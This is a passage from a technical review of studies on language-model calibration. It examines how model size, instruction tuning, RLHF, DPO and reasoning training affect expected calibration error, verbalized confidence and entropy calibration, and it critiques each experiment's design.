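ECE fell in all four comparisons. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a shortage of training data limited the image classifiers but not the language models, so a larger language model could use its extra capacity to fit the distribution of text. This agrees with the theoretical argument that networks become overconfident by fitting a small training set perfectly.

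Accuracy also rose in all four comparisons, and it may explain most of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues computed ECE over every answer option, not just the chosen one. Suppose a model always puts all its probability on one of four options and is right with frequency $a$. A quarter of the options then have confidence 1 and a gap of $1-a$. The other three quarters have confidence 0 and a gap of $(1-a)/3$. The total is

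$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac14(1-a) + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{1-a}{3} = \tfrac12(1-a).$$

If this model's accuracy rose from 0.769 to 0.816 and its confidence did not change, its ECE would fall by about 0.024. UnifiedQA's ECE fell by 0.028, and most of its confidences were in fact close to 0 or 1.

Size mattered less than the training objective. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA to widen the margin between right and wrong options, its accuracy on the multiple-choice group stayed at 0.769 and its ECE fell to 0.057, below that of the original 11-billion-parameter model.

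### Question format and size in larger models

BIG-bench is a large collection of tasks from many research groups. According to Kadavath and colleagues, its developers reported in 2022 that calibration improves with model size. Kadavath and colleagues then used its multiple-choice tasks to test four base models of their own, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same training setup and were pretrained on 850 billion tokens.

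Each prompt listed the possible answers with letters, such as "(B) George Washington", and the model only had to give the letter. In this format, ECE fell as model size increased, and RMS calibration error followed a similar curve. The 52-billion-parameter model's curve on the reliability diagram was close to the diagonal, even without example questions in the prompt. Adding five examples improved calibration further.

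The good results depended on this format. The same models were worse calibrated with BIG-bench's default prompt, which lists the options without letters and makes the model write out the whole answer. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" on MMLU, accuracy fell sharply and confidence in that option became much less accurate, because even the largest model chose it too rarely. Including twenty examples in the prompt didn't fix this. So a model that is well calibrated when comparing concrete options can still be poorly calibrated when judging whether any of them is right.

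Calibration recovered when the researchers showed a single proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false. ECE again fell with size, and the largest model was well calibrated except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident.

Large models were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This is surprising because myths in the training text could make a model overconfident. The lettered multiple-choice format may make a myth easier to identify than an open question would, because it shows the true answer next to the myth.

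Kadavath and colleagues then plotted accuracy against ECE for all BIG-bench tasks and saw no noticeable correlation. This is evidence that the models lowered their confidence on hard tasks, because near-constant high confidence would have given those tasks a much higher ECE than easy ones.

However, the plot doesn't show whether accuracy explains why calibration improves with size, because it compares easy tasks with hard ones, while the size trend compares weak models with strong ones on the same tasks. If a more capable model were better calibrated on every task, the plot would still show no correlation. Chance could also hide a weak correlation, since ECE is noisy on tasks with few problems.

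### Judging their own answers

Kadavath and colleagues used P(True) to test whether the models could judge their own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 50%. With examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases.

On a set of programming problems, the Brier score did not fall with model size, because the smallest models almost never wrote a working program. A model that is nearly always wrong can get an excellent Brier score by giving every answer a low probability of being correct. For instance, a model with 2% accuracy and a constant confidence of 2% has a Brier score of about 0.02. To score as well, a stronger model must distinguish its working programs from its broken ones, which is harder.

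A better sign of improvement was that answers a model rated more than 50% likely to be correct were right much more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. The comparison tests whether a model can tell which of its answers are right, which higher accuracy alone does not guarantee.

The researchers also trained the models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on TriviaQA, the larger models were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, and the smallest had the highest calibration error. On unfamiliar tasks, the larger models were better at ranking questions by how likely they were to answer them correctly, as measured by AUROC, but their calibration was often poor. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a story passage, the 52-billion-parameter model gave low probabilities to nearly every question.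 Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 50%.

### Lower calibration error at constant accuracy

Calibration is easier to separate from accuracy in the Pythia models. The family has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Zhu and colleagues tested them on three tasks.

The models predicted the next token at a random position in ordinary text. Expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. This fits the theory, which predicts that both small and large models will be calibrated on the pretraining task.

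In the second task, the models had to produce the first token of a name in a Wikipedia text, which tests factual memory. Accuracy and calibration both improved clearly with size, so the result fits either explanation.

On MMLU, ECE fell with each step up in size, although accuracy barely changed and was only slightly above random guessing at every size. The fall in ECE must therefore have come from changes in the models' confidence. Zhu and colleagues' histograms show that larger models gave lower confidences, in a narrower range.

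If a model's accuracy on four-option questions is at chance (25%) and it is overconfident throughout, its ECE is about its average confidence minus 0.25. If ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.05, for example, average confidence would have fallen from 45% to 30%. It could not fall below 25%, because the most likely of four options has at least a quarter of the probability. A model that spread its probability evenly would be perfectly calibrated on these questions without knowing any of the answers.

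Zhu and colleagues conclude that larger models may be more aware of what they can't do. A simpler possible explanation is that small models favour some answer letter for reasons unrelated to the question, and larger ones have lost this bias. ECE would fall in both cases. AUROC could not distinguish between these explanations either, because a model that guesses on nearly every question has few known answers for its confidence to separate from the guesses.

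The result therefore shows that calibration error can fall with model size while accuracy stays the same, but only for models that answer almost no questions correctly. Such models need only learn to assign low confidence, while a model that answers half the questions correctly must also learn to tell which of its answers are correct.

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test of training length, using saved versions of the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. On next-token prediction, ECE dropped early and then stayed low while accuracy continued to rise. On MMLU, accuracy barely rose while ECE generally fell, although ECE went up at the last saved version, after 143,000 training steps. Zhu and colleagues suspect overfitting, but there are no later versions to test this on.

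They also tested four other families. ECE fell steadily with size in OPT, Llama 2 and FLAN-T5, but the original LLaMA models had outliers. LLaMA and Llama 2 come in only a few sizes, and their developers did not release versions from different points in training, so it's hard to tell whether an outlier is a real exception or an accident of one training run.

### Longer answers

A multiple-choice letter is a single token, but users usually want sentences or paragraphs. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, compared models on eight tasks with answers of different lengths. They took the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence in an answer. For paragraphs, they used GPT-3.5 to split the text into separate claims and GPT-4 to check each claim, mostly against Wikipedia. Averaging their ECE values over the tasks of each length gives:

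| Length of answer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase (3 tasks) | 0.136 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.109 |
| Sentence (2 tasks) | 0.114 | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| Paragraph (3 tasks) | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.168 | 0.162 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family are better calibrated on short answers, but not necessarily on longer ones. The averages are consistent with this, but all the cases where the larger model was not better calibrated come from the LLaMA family. In Llama 2, the larger model was slightly better calibrated at every length.

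Results vary a lot between tasks. From the smallest to the largest LLaMA model, ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.105 on biographies but rose from 0.102 to 0.165 on descriptions of a wider range of subjects. One exception among the phrase-level tasks was questions that people had typed into Google, where the largest of the three LLaMA models had the highest ECE.

The comparison with that model does not isolate the effect of size, because Liu and colleagues compressed its weights to about 4 bits each to fit it on one graphics card but ran the 13-billion-parameter models at 16 bits. The compressed model was also less accurate in places. On TriviaQA, 46% of the most confident half of its answers were correct, compared with 56% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet its ECE was much lower, at 0.052 against 0.133. Without the compressed model, only two comparisons of size remain, and they give conflicting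 results for paragraphs.

Chance may explain some of the differences. One of the sentence-level tasks has only 293 test questions. With ten equally filled bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 30% accuracy would get an ECE of nearly 0.07 on that many questions. The three LLaMA models scored between 0.108 and 0.142.

The geometric mean is also a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 90%, their geometric mean is 90%, but the model would write that exact sequence only 35% of the time. Neither number is the semantic confidence. The theory of calibrated pretraining makes no prediction about the geometric mean, so poor results on long answers do not contradict it.

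Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower ECE than most of the larger models. On the Google questions its ECE was 0.045, but only 6% of the answers in its more confident half were right. Its ECE was low because its answers were mostly wrong and its confidence in them was low, much as with the Pythia models on MMLU. A weak model can therefore look well calibrated in comparisons across families.

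### Text with no right answer

For stories and other open-ended text, no answer key exists. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, therefore compare a model's uncertainty about its own writing with its loss on human writing. A model $\hat p$ is *entropy calibrated* if

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim \hat p}\,[-\ln \hat p(\hat y)]}_{\text{entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\,[-\ln \hat p(y)]}_{\text{loss on human text}},$$

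where $\hat y$ is text from the model and $y$ is text from people. If entropy is too low, the model is overconfident and tends to repeat itself. If it is too high, the model is underconfident and its text becomes incoherent.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, from 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, short stories and programming problems. At the start of a passage, the entropy of the model's output was close to its loss on human text. The entropy then rose steadily as the model wrote, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. So a model can be nearly calibrated on each next token of human text, yet its entropy can still rise as it continues from its own output.

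To measure the effect of size, the researchers fitted a power law, in which calibration error is proportional to model size raised to an exponent. An exponent of zero means size has no effect.

| Families | Exponent, Wikipedia and stories | Exponent, programs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Llama 2 | about 0.0 | about −0.2 |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | about −0.13 | about −0.35 |

Reducing error tenfold requires a model about 700 times as large if the exponent is −0.35, and about 50 million times as large if it is −0.13. For Pythia and Llama 2, the fit predicts almost no improvement on ordinary text at any size.

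Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a simple model of rare words. Imagine that a program learns by counting $m$ words of text, and that the frequency of a word is proportional to its rank in order of frequency raised to the power $-\alpha$. Words near rank $m^{1/\alpha}$ then appear about once in the training text, and the number of words seen exactly once grows in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha}$. When the program writes, the probability that its next word is one of these rare words is proportional to

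$$\frac{m^{1/\alpha}}{m} = m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

The model has little data on what follows a rare word, so generating one derails the rest of the text and raises its entropy. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because a larger sample always contains new rare words.

For the stories, $\alpha$ was 1.114, which gives a predicted exponent of −0.10, so a tenfold reduction in calibration error would need $10^{10}$ times as much data. For programs, $\alpha$ was 1.5, which gives −0.33. The theory correctly predicts faster improvement on programs, but the evidence comes from only three datasets, and the theory doesn't explain why the newer families do better than the older ones on the same text. Cao and colleagues suspect changes in the mix of pretraining data. Most of the developers have not published that mix, so part of the apparent effect of size may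 differ between training recipes.

These results are compatible with the falling ECE on multiple-choice questions. Entropy calibration measures errors that build up over as many as 1,024 tokens, and it does not measure whether statements are true.

### Stated confidence that hardly changes

For verbalized confidence, rising accuracy explains nearly all of the trend with model size. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Shen asked each for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 on school science problems from ARC-Challenge and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

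For every model and test, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%, even for models that did no better than guessing. Accuracy rose with size in every family. Shen concludes that ECE fell because accuracy climbed towards a nearly fixed level of confidence, and that larger models were no more cautious. The results for two families on ARC-Challenge show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
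|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.255 | 0.687 | 0.94 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.726 | 0.224 | 0.95 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.892 | 0.068 | 0.96 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.83 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.88 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.98 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.92 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.94 | 0.655 |

A model's average confidence is at most the sum of its accuracy and ECE, and equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. In the Gemma family, the sum changed by only 0.02 while ECE fell by 90%. AUROC stayed close to 0.5, so the largest Gemma model's confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes. These results are very close to the artificial case of a model with constant confidence and rising accuracy.

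The Qwen models fit the pattern less closely. ECE rose slightly between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters although accuracy improved, apparently because stated confidence rose even more. AUROC increased from 0.522 in the smallest model to 0.655 in the largest, and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. So the larger Qwen models were somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they improved far less than the overall fall in ECE suggests.

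Shen also corrected the stated confidences with Platt scaling, fitting two parameters on 200 questions per test. On ARC-Challenge, this cut the ECE of the smallest Gemma model from 0.687 to 0.030, while a model twelve times its size had an uncorrected ECE of 0.068. The correction therefore had a larger effect on ECE than the whole range of model sizes in that family. It did not change the order of the confidences, so the AUROC stayed at 0.516.

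These models had all been through post-training, and Shen ran them in compressed form, so the results may not apply to base models. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right answer was always the first option, so a model that always chose "A" would have had perfect accuracy. Shen therefore shuffled the options before the test.

### Comparing models on the same answers

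Researchers could remove the effect of accuracy by comparing models only on questions to which they all give the same answer. The models would then be right on the same questions, so any difference in Brier score would come from their confidence.

This selection would limit the conclusions that the result supports. Models are most likely to agree on easy questions and on widespread misconceptions. The comparison would leave out every question that the larger model got right and a smaller one got wrong, and every question that they got wrong in different ways. A larger model might judge its own knowledge better on those questions and still score worse on the questions that remain.

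A small rise in confidence would be enough to make the larger model score worse. Suppose 90% of the shared answers are right. A model that is 90% confident in each has a Brier score of 0.090, and a model that is 99% confident in each has a score of 0.098. With 1,400 questions, this difference would be several times larger than chance variation. The comparison would also need more than a few models, because the scores of three models would follow the order of their sizes, from best to worst, one time in six by chance.

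### Size, accuracy and the type of confidence

The evidence that larger models are better calibrated is strongest for token-probability confidence on lettered options. ECE falls with size in several families of base models, and in Pythia it falls even without a gain in accuracy. The ECE of verbalized confidence also falls with size in Shen's models, but this trend would largely disappear if accuracy stayed the same. Nakkiran and colleagues found no size trend in the calibration of semantic confidence across a much larger set of base models. In long generated text, calibration improves slowly with size or not at all.

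None of these experiments varies size alone. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model has 65 times as many parameters as their smallest and was trained on the same number of tokens, so its training also took far more computation. The Pythia checkpoints suggest that longer training can lower ECE on MMLU much as greater size does. Testing the effect of parameter count alone would require training small models for long enough to use as much computation as the large ones.

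Studies with a single training run for each size also can't measure how much calibration varies between runs. If a developer trained the same LLaMA model twice, with the data in a different random order each time, its ECE might differ as much between the two runs as it does between two sizes. Several runs of each size would show whether the LLaMA outliers are real exceptions.

Most of the size series also stop at models that make many mistakes on the test questions. As accuracy approaches 100%, overconfidence can raise ECE less, and a trend fitted to weaker models may not continue. AUROC would then be the main way to distinguish a model that is less confident in its rare mistakes from one that is equally confident in every answer, but few of these studies report AUROC by size.

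## Experiments that compare a model before and after post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training holds the base model fixed. Accuracy also usually changes little, which largely avoids the problem that makes size trends hard to interpret. If accuracy stays the same and the model is overconfident both before and after, any rise in ECE equals the rise in average confidence. Most of these experiments support the common account's claim that preference fine-tuning makes calibration worse, but the size of the effect varies, and one experiment points to instruction tuning instead.

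### GPT-4

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU and used the log-probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's confidence in each option. It sorted the options into bins by confidence and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched how often it was right, but post-training made the match significantly worse.

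Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the RLHF model's worse calibration. The base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. Those were not the MMLU questions used in the calibration test, but the results suggest that post-training changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge.

The plot includes all four answer options, which makes overconfidence look milder than it is. As in the T5 experiments, including them all halves the ECE of a model that is certain of every answer it chooses.

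GPT-4's high accuracy also limits how large its calibration error can be. The base model's five-shot accuracy on MMLU was 86.4%. If the questions in the calibration test were about as hard, and post-training left accuracy unchanged, an overconfident model's ECE on its chosen options could not exceed 0.136. If the ECE covered all four options, a model that was certain of every choice would score only 0.068. An ECE that would be small for a weaker model could therefore be close to the maximum for GPT-4.

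OpenAI says it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, but it withholds the model's size, its training data and the details of its training method. It compares only the pretrained model with the post-trained one, so the result cannot show which part of post-training worsened calibration. Part of the reward came from GPT-4 classifiers that checked, for instance, whether the model refused harmful requests in the desired style. That part of the reward did not depend on whether the model knew the answer to an exam question.

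Post-training can also change accuracy on other tests. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's base model was only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF version was much more accurate. A before-and-after comparison of calibration on those questions would have mixed a change in accuracy with a change in confidence.

### One temperature for three tests

Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick experiment on a model they had trained from their own base models, using RLHF to make it helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, which didn't surprise them because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Dividing the model's logits by 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on three evaluations.

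A temperature of 2.5 is a large correction. If a model assigns 97% to one option and 1% to each of the other three, the corrected probabilities are about 68% and 11%.

The result is more convincing because the same temperature worked on all three evaluations. Fitting a separate temperature to each could have hidden differences in how RLHF distorted the model's confidence. The result also shows that the model's confidence still contained information after RLHF, because a corrected curve can lie near the diagonal over a range of confidences only if the model is right more often when it is more confident.

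Kadavath and colleagues point to a similar result from earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored very close to a base model run at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature sharpens all of a model's predictions, and RLHF seems to have acted partly the same way on more than one kind of test.

They warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. The theory predicts this if the reward strongly favours the likelier answer on some questions and not at all on others. Their experiment compared only the base model with the finished RLHF model, so it doesn't show how calibration changed at each stage in between.

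### Instruction tuning on synthetic and human text

Zhu and colleagues tested the stages separately, starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. They fine-tuned it on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated with an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by thousands of volunteers. They kept about 11,000 single exchanges in English from OpenAssistant, and cut the datasets to the same size when comparing them. They trained each model for three passes through the data and measured ECE on next-token prediction, on names in Wikipedia text and on MMLU.

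Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. Training on the Alpaca dataset did the most harm when the researchers updated all of the model's weights, and training on OpenAssistant did less. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it had become better at following instructions. Its calibration then quickly deteriorated.

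Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca harms calibration more than OpenAssistant does because it is less varied. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 175 seed tasks, and many of them are similar in form and content. When the researchers mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. They acknowledge that their explanation rests mostly on intuition. The two datasets also differ in tone and in who wrote them, so a better test would compare a varied synthetic dataset with a repetitive one.

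Synthetic data could also cause overconfidence by leaving out the uncertainty of the model that generated them. Suppose that model assigns 70% probability to an answer but nearly always outputs its most likely answer. The data will then contain that answer almost every time, and a model that fits them well will assign it nearly 100% probability.

The harm from instruction tuning is compatible with the theory, even though this stage still minimizes cross-entropy. Cross-entropy encourages calibration on text like the training data, and a few thousand instructions are much less varied than a pretraining corpus. Repeating the examples further weakens the theoretical case for good calibration. With 11,000 examples and 128 examples per update, three epochs take only about 260 updates, but the model sees every example three times. Its loss on those examples is then a poorer guide to its loss on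 new text, as it was for the overconfident image classifiers.

The effect of longer training fits this explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that longer training generally improved calibration during pretraining but worsened it in almost all of their instruction-tuning runs.

Models trained with a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged, were better calibrated than fully fine-tuned models on all three tasks. Additional epochs often changed the LoRA models' ECE by only about 0.001, while the fully fine-tuned models became visibly worse. On MMLU, a LoRA model trained on Alpaca was better calibrated than LLaMA after the first epoch. Since the instructions were the same, the damage must depend partly on how much fine-tuning changes the model, not just on the data.

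### RLHF after instruction tuning

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model they had trained on Alpaca for three epochs. The preference data contained responses to Alpaca instructions from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML, an older instruction-tuned model. GPT-4 ranked the responses instead of people. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model and then optimized the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF.

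Expected calibration error (ECE) did not rise significantly during three epochs of RLHF. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RLHF might not harm calibration further once a model has been instruction-tuned.

However, the RLHF experiments used LoRA, which had also limited the damage from instruction tuning. Full fine-tuning had produced the largest rise in ECE. A fair comparison of the two stages would use the same training method for both.

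Alpaca may also have already made the starting model overconfident, in which case even strong preference training could have had little visible effect on its ECE. A reward strong enough to raise an answer's probability from 70% to 94.5% would raise a probability of 95% to only 99.3%.

Zhu and colleagues also don't report how much RLHF raised the reward. If it barely rose, the stable ECE would be weak evidence about the effect of successful preference training on calibration.

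### From Mistral to Zephyr

Nakkiran and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with three related models: the Mistral 7B base model, an instruction-tuned version of it called Zephyr, and a version of Zephyr that had also been through DPO. The difference between the two Zephyr models shows the effect of adding DPO.

The researchers measured semantic confidence on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five example questions with answers. They sampled 50 responses per question and grouped those with the same meaning, using another language model where simple text matching was not enough. They then calculated SmoothECE with a fixed neighbourhood width of 0.05, which makes it behave more like ordinary binned ECE.

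When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated, which agrees with the theory.

Semantic confidence is very sensitive to how much preference training sharpens a model's answer distribution. If DPO raised the probability of the model's most common answer from 70% to 94.5%, about 47 of the 50 samples would give that answer, up from 35, even though it wouldn't be correct any more often.

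This experiment separates the stages better than the GPT-4 comparison, but it covers only one base model and one DPO recipe. A different dataset or a stronger KL penalty might have harmed calibration less. The results for chain-of-thought answers are also incomplete, because Nakkiran and colleagues tested such answers only on mathematics, and on the harder problems the base model did not finish its answers within the maximum length.

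### RLHF from two starting points

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, found that RLHF could improve or worsen calibration. Like Zhu and colleagues, they used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They ran RLHF on plain LLaMA and on a version they had first instruction-tuned on 12,379 examples from Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees.

They also tested SuperHF, their own alternative to RLHF. The language model writes several responses to a prompt (for example, 16), and a reward model picks the best. The language model then trains on that response with a cross-entropy loss, plus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

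To measure calibration, the researchers took each model's probabilities for the four answer letters on MMLU and sorted all of them into ten bins of equal width. They then averaged the squared distance between the resulting curve and the diagonal. This is not ECE, but its square root is on the same scale as a gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Model | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
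| LLaMA | 0.0212 | 0.146 |
| LLaMA, then RLHF | 0.0162 | 0.127 |
| LLaMA, then SuperHF | 0.0158 | 0.126 |
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | 0.0081 | 0.090 |
| Instruction-tuned, then RLHF | 0.0102 | 0.101 |
| Instruction-tuned, then SuperHF | 0.0050 | 0.071 |

Instruction tuning had the largest effect, and it improved calibration. RLHF had smaller effects, lowering calibration error when applied to plain LLaMA and raising it when applied to the instruction-tuned model.

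The effects of RLHF are small enough that a few answers could have caused them. The score appears to weight every bin equally, regardless of how many answers it holds. If so, one bin whose gap grew from 0.20 to 0.25 would account for the entire rise after instruction tuning, even if it held only a few options. The bins in use also differed between models, and neither plain LLaMA nor the SuperHF model trained from it gave any option enough confidence to reach the highest bin.

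The drop in calibration error from plain LLaMA is weak evidence that reward training improves calibration, because RLHF did not significantly raise the reward from that starting point. RLHF did change the model's confidence, since some options now reached the highest confidence bin. If plain LLaMA was underconfident on MMLU, even slight sharpening would have improved its calibration.

From the instruction-tuned model, RLHF raised the reward much more, and calibration became slightly worse. From the same starting point, SuperHF reached a higher reward than RLHF and also lowered the calibration error, so a larger gain in reward does not always come with a larger loss of calibration.

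Mukobi and colleagues suggest that SuperHF improves calibration because it trains with cross-entropy, but this can be only part of the explanation. Cross-entropy trains a model to match its training text, and here that text is responses that a reward model scored highly, which are not a representative sample of correct answers.

The KL penalty may also matter, because the two methods calculate it in opposite directions. RLHF uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the new model's answers, while SuperHF uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the starting model's. Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and training moves them to 99.9% and 0.1%. The RLHF penalty is 0.35 and would rise only to about 0.36 if the first answer reached 100%. The SuperHF penalty is already 1.46 and grows without limit as the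 second answer's probability approaches zero. SuperHF therefore discourages near-certainty more strongly. The calibration test doesn't separate this effect from that of the cross-entropy loss.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Confidence and test | Effect of instruction tuning | Effect of preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Token probability, part of MMLU | Not measured separately | Worse after all post-training |
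| Kadavath and colleagues | Token probability, three evaluations | Not measured separately | Much worse, largely repaired by one temperature |
| Zhu and colleagues | Token probability, three tasks | Usually worse | Little further change |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Semantic confidence, open questions | Better calibrated than after DPO | Significantly worse |
| Mukobi and colleagues, plain LLaMA | Token probability, MMLU | Skipped | Slightly better |
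| Mukobi and colleagues, instruction-tuned | Token probability, MMLU | Better | Slightly worse with RLHF, better with SuperHF |

Nakkiran and colleagues caution that studies of post-training use different kinds of confidence and are not directly comparable. This could explain why their results differ from those of Zhu and colleagues. But neither the kind of confidence nor the choice of task can explain the whole conflict, because three of the studies used the probabilities of answer letters on MMLU and still disagree. Calibration also changed in broadly similar ways on all three tasks in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

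Instruction tuning sometimes improves calibration on MMLU, possibly because it trains the model to answer with a letter. A base model that doesn't reliably follow this format may spread its probability too widely. A little instruction tuning can correct this before longer training makes the model overconfident. The Dolly model and the OpenAssistant model after one epoch both fit this pattern.

The training data probably matter too. The Dolly and OpenAssistant examples came from people, while the examples that harmed calibration most came from a language model. But Zephyr's training data also included text from other language models, and its instruction-tuned version was still better calibrated than its DPO version. Synthetic data may therefore harm calibration only when they lack variety or when training repeats them too often.

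I think the most plausible explanation for the differences between the RLHF results is how strongly each model was optimized. Zhu and colleagues and Mukobi and colleagues both used TRL, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models. Mukobi and colleagues spent months adapting it to LLaMA. In their search for good settings, the reward increased in only 15% of RLHF runs, and training broke down in 37%. By contrast, calibration clearly worsened in GPT-4 and in Kadavath and colleagues' model, whose developers had far more experience with RLHF. It also clearly worsened in Zephyr, which used DPO and so avoided reinforcement learning.

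None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, which would require training the same instruction-tuned model with KL penalties of different strengths and measuring its calibration after each run. Mukobi and colleagues varied the penalty in SuperHF, but they measured reward and the similarity of the model's responses rather than calibration. Without a penalty, the model earned the highest reward, but its responses became very similar. A large enough penalty kept the responses almost as varied as LLaMA's and lowered the reward slightly. Calibration may follow the same pattern, since a model that concentrates on fewer responses also gives each of them a higher probability.

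### Accuracy and model size

Changes in accuracy are unlikely to explain these results. The two GPT-4 versions had similar exam scores, and Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy generally remained stable, with some variation between datasets and training methods. Mukobi and colleagues found no significant difference in average benchmark performance between LLaMA and the models they trained from it. Similar averages rule out the large gains in accuracy that explain much of the trend with model size, although the models may have answered different questions correctly.

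These experiments can't show whether larger models lose more calibration in post-training. The LLaMA and Mistral models all have about 7 billion parameters, OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4's size, and Kadavath and colleagues describe no size trend for RLHF. The closest evidence comes from the wider set of models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested. Among the mostly overconfident combinations of model and response style, ECE had little correlation with accuracy beyond what its ceiling imposes.

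Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, the loss of calibration from post-training looks smaller in more accurate models. Suppose two base models are perfectly calibrated, one with 60% accuracy and the other with 90%, and post-training halves the gap between average confidence and 100% in both without changing their accuracy. Average confidence rises from 60% to 80% in the weaker model and from 90% to 95% in the stronger one. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore rises by 0.20 in the weaker model and by only 0.05 in the stronger one, although the proportional change was the same.

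### Reasoning models

Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and these models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Rewarding correct answers makes the model put too much probability on the more likely answer, and it doesn't directly train the model to state its confidence accurately. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the reward is the same whether the model's stated confidence is 60% or 95%.

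Even so, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than comparable models without this training or mode of answering. The paper compares six reasoning models with counterparts of similar size, about 32 billion parameters:

| Reasoning model | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and OR1-Preview | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
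| GLM-Z1-0414 | GLM-4-0414 |
| EXAONE-Deep | EXAONE-3.5-Instruct |
| Qwen3 in thinking mode | Qwen3 in non-thinking mode |

The test questions came from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a set of factual questions with unambiguous answers. Chain of thought barely improves accuracy on such questions, so each reasoning model was about as accurate as its counterpart. The researchers gave both the same instructions and measured ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. Because accuracy was similar, a lower ECE is much better evidence of better confidence estimates than it would be on mathematics problems, where reasoning also raises accuracy.

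However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the counterparts had already been post-trained. Most of the pairs therefore compare two different training recipes. R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason by imitating a larger reasoning model's output. In the Qwen3 pair, the same model answers with and without thinking first, so any difference comes from how it answers, not from its training.

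Reasoning may help because the model can consider what it has written before it states a confidence, which a model that answers immediately can't do. For instance, it might recall two possible answers to a trivia question, fail to rule one out, and state a lower confidence as a result.

This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that chain of thought can harm semantic confidence. Semantic confidence is the same for every attempt at a question, but a model's verbalized confidence can be higher when its reasoning has gone well than when it has not. The same training could therefore improve verbalized confidence and damage semantic confidence.

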